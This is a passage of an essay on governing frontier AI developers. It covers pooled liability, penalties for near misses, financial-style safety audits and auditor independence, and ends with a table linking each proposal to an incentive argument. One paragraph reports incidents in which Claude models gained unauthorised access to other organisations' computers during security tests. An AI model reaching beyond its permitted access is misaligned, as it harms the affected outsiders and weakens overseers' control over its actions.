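One of Weil's two proposals for covering damages beyond what insurers can pay would make every frontier developer contribute when any of them causes a catastrophe, much as American law can make every reactor owner contribute after a nuclear accident. With five developers worth $1 trillion each, up to $5 trillion would be available to pay a claim. The company deciding on a release would still have only its own $1 trillion to lose, so its incentives would hardly change. But its rivals would have a strong reason to watch it and to support rules that bind every developer.

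Courts could also punish a near miss while the company can still pay. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes, and the delay would cut the chance of one from 10% to 5%. If a near miss would cost the owners more than $300 billion, they would wait, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay that much. Of the liability measures, this comes closest to changing the decision in the example. But someone would have to prove how close the company had come to a catastrophe. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual loss, which may be small in a near miss. A fine that Congress set in advance might be easier to defend.

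### Auditing safety as companies audit their accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their financial reports accurate, and many companies must also have an independent auditor check the assessment. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang proposes similar rules for the controls that keep AI systems safe. Outside auditors would test these controls regularly, and regulators would investigate serious weaknesses.

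Zhang's best evidence is four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other and set up the test environments wrongly. An auditor can find mistakes like these without understanding how a model thinks, by checking who approved the test, whether anyone inspected the settings and what happened after the first alarm.

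Zhang also hopes that shareholders will become a powerful group in favour of safety, because an accident could wipe out their investment. The release example suggests a limit to this, because its owners already know the exact risk and choose to release the model anyway. Better information would not change their minds. Disclosure would help investors most when managers were hiding failures that could cost the company a large part of its value.

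Regulators could still act on an auditor's report, insurers could use it to price coverage more accurately, and employees could see from it that managers had ignored a warning. Managers who had to sign a public safety statement would also find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false financial report, and Congress could set a similar penalty for false safety reports.

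An audit's value depends on the auditor's independence. Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own auditors will pick lenient ones, as banks did when they shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer, or an insurer could hire the auditor and lose money if the report was wrong. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $1 billion over five years on expanding independent AI assessment, with Accenture contributing the same amount. This spending would increase the supply of auditors, but their largest customers would still be the companies they audit.

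The rules would also cover too few companies if they applied only to publicly traded ones. Anthropic, Google and SpaceX would have to comply, but OpenAI could avoid the audits by staying private. Congress could instead apply the rules to any company that trains frontier models. It would then be regulating a dangerous activity to protect the public, and the audits could cover harm to outsiders even when it would cost shareholders nothing.

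### Which part of the incentive argument each proposal addresses

The incentive argument claims that corporate structure shapes incentives, incentives shape decisions, decisions lead to harm, and a different structure would lower the danger. The fourth link concerns remedies, so it applies to every proposal. The final column of the table shows what each proposal would need to satisfy it.

| Proposal | Link it acts on | How it acts | What it needs to reduce the danger |
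|---|---|---|---|
| Profit caps | Structure to incentives | Investors well above the cap lose nothing by waiting | Caps low enough to reach, and investors who accept them |
| Cash pay for evaluators | Incentives to decisions | Evaluators lose no money when they advise delay | Managers who act on the advice |
| Wider ownership | Structure to incentives | Owners bear more of the harm to the public | Small shareholders with most of the votes, or strict regulation |
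| Compulsory insurance | Structure to incentives; decisions to harm | Premiums offset some of the protection of limited liability, and a mutual can fund safety research | A specialised insurer, and other penalties for the largest risks |
| Safety audits | Incentives to decisions | Managers find it harder to hide neglected precautions | Auditors whom developers don't choose, and a regulator that can act on their findings |
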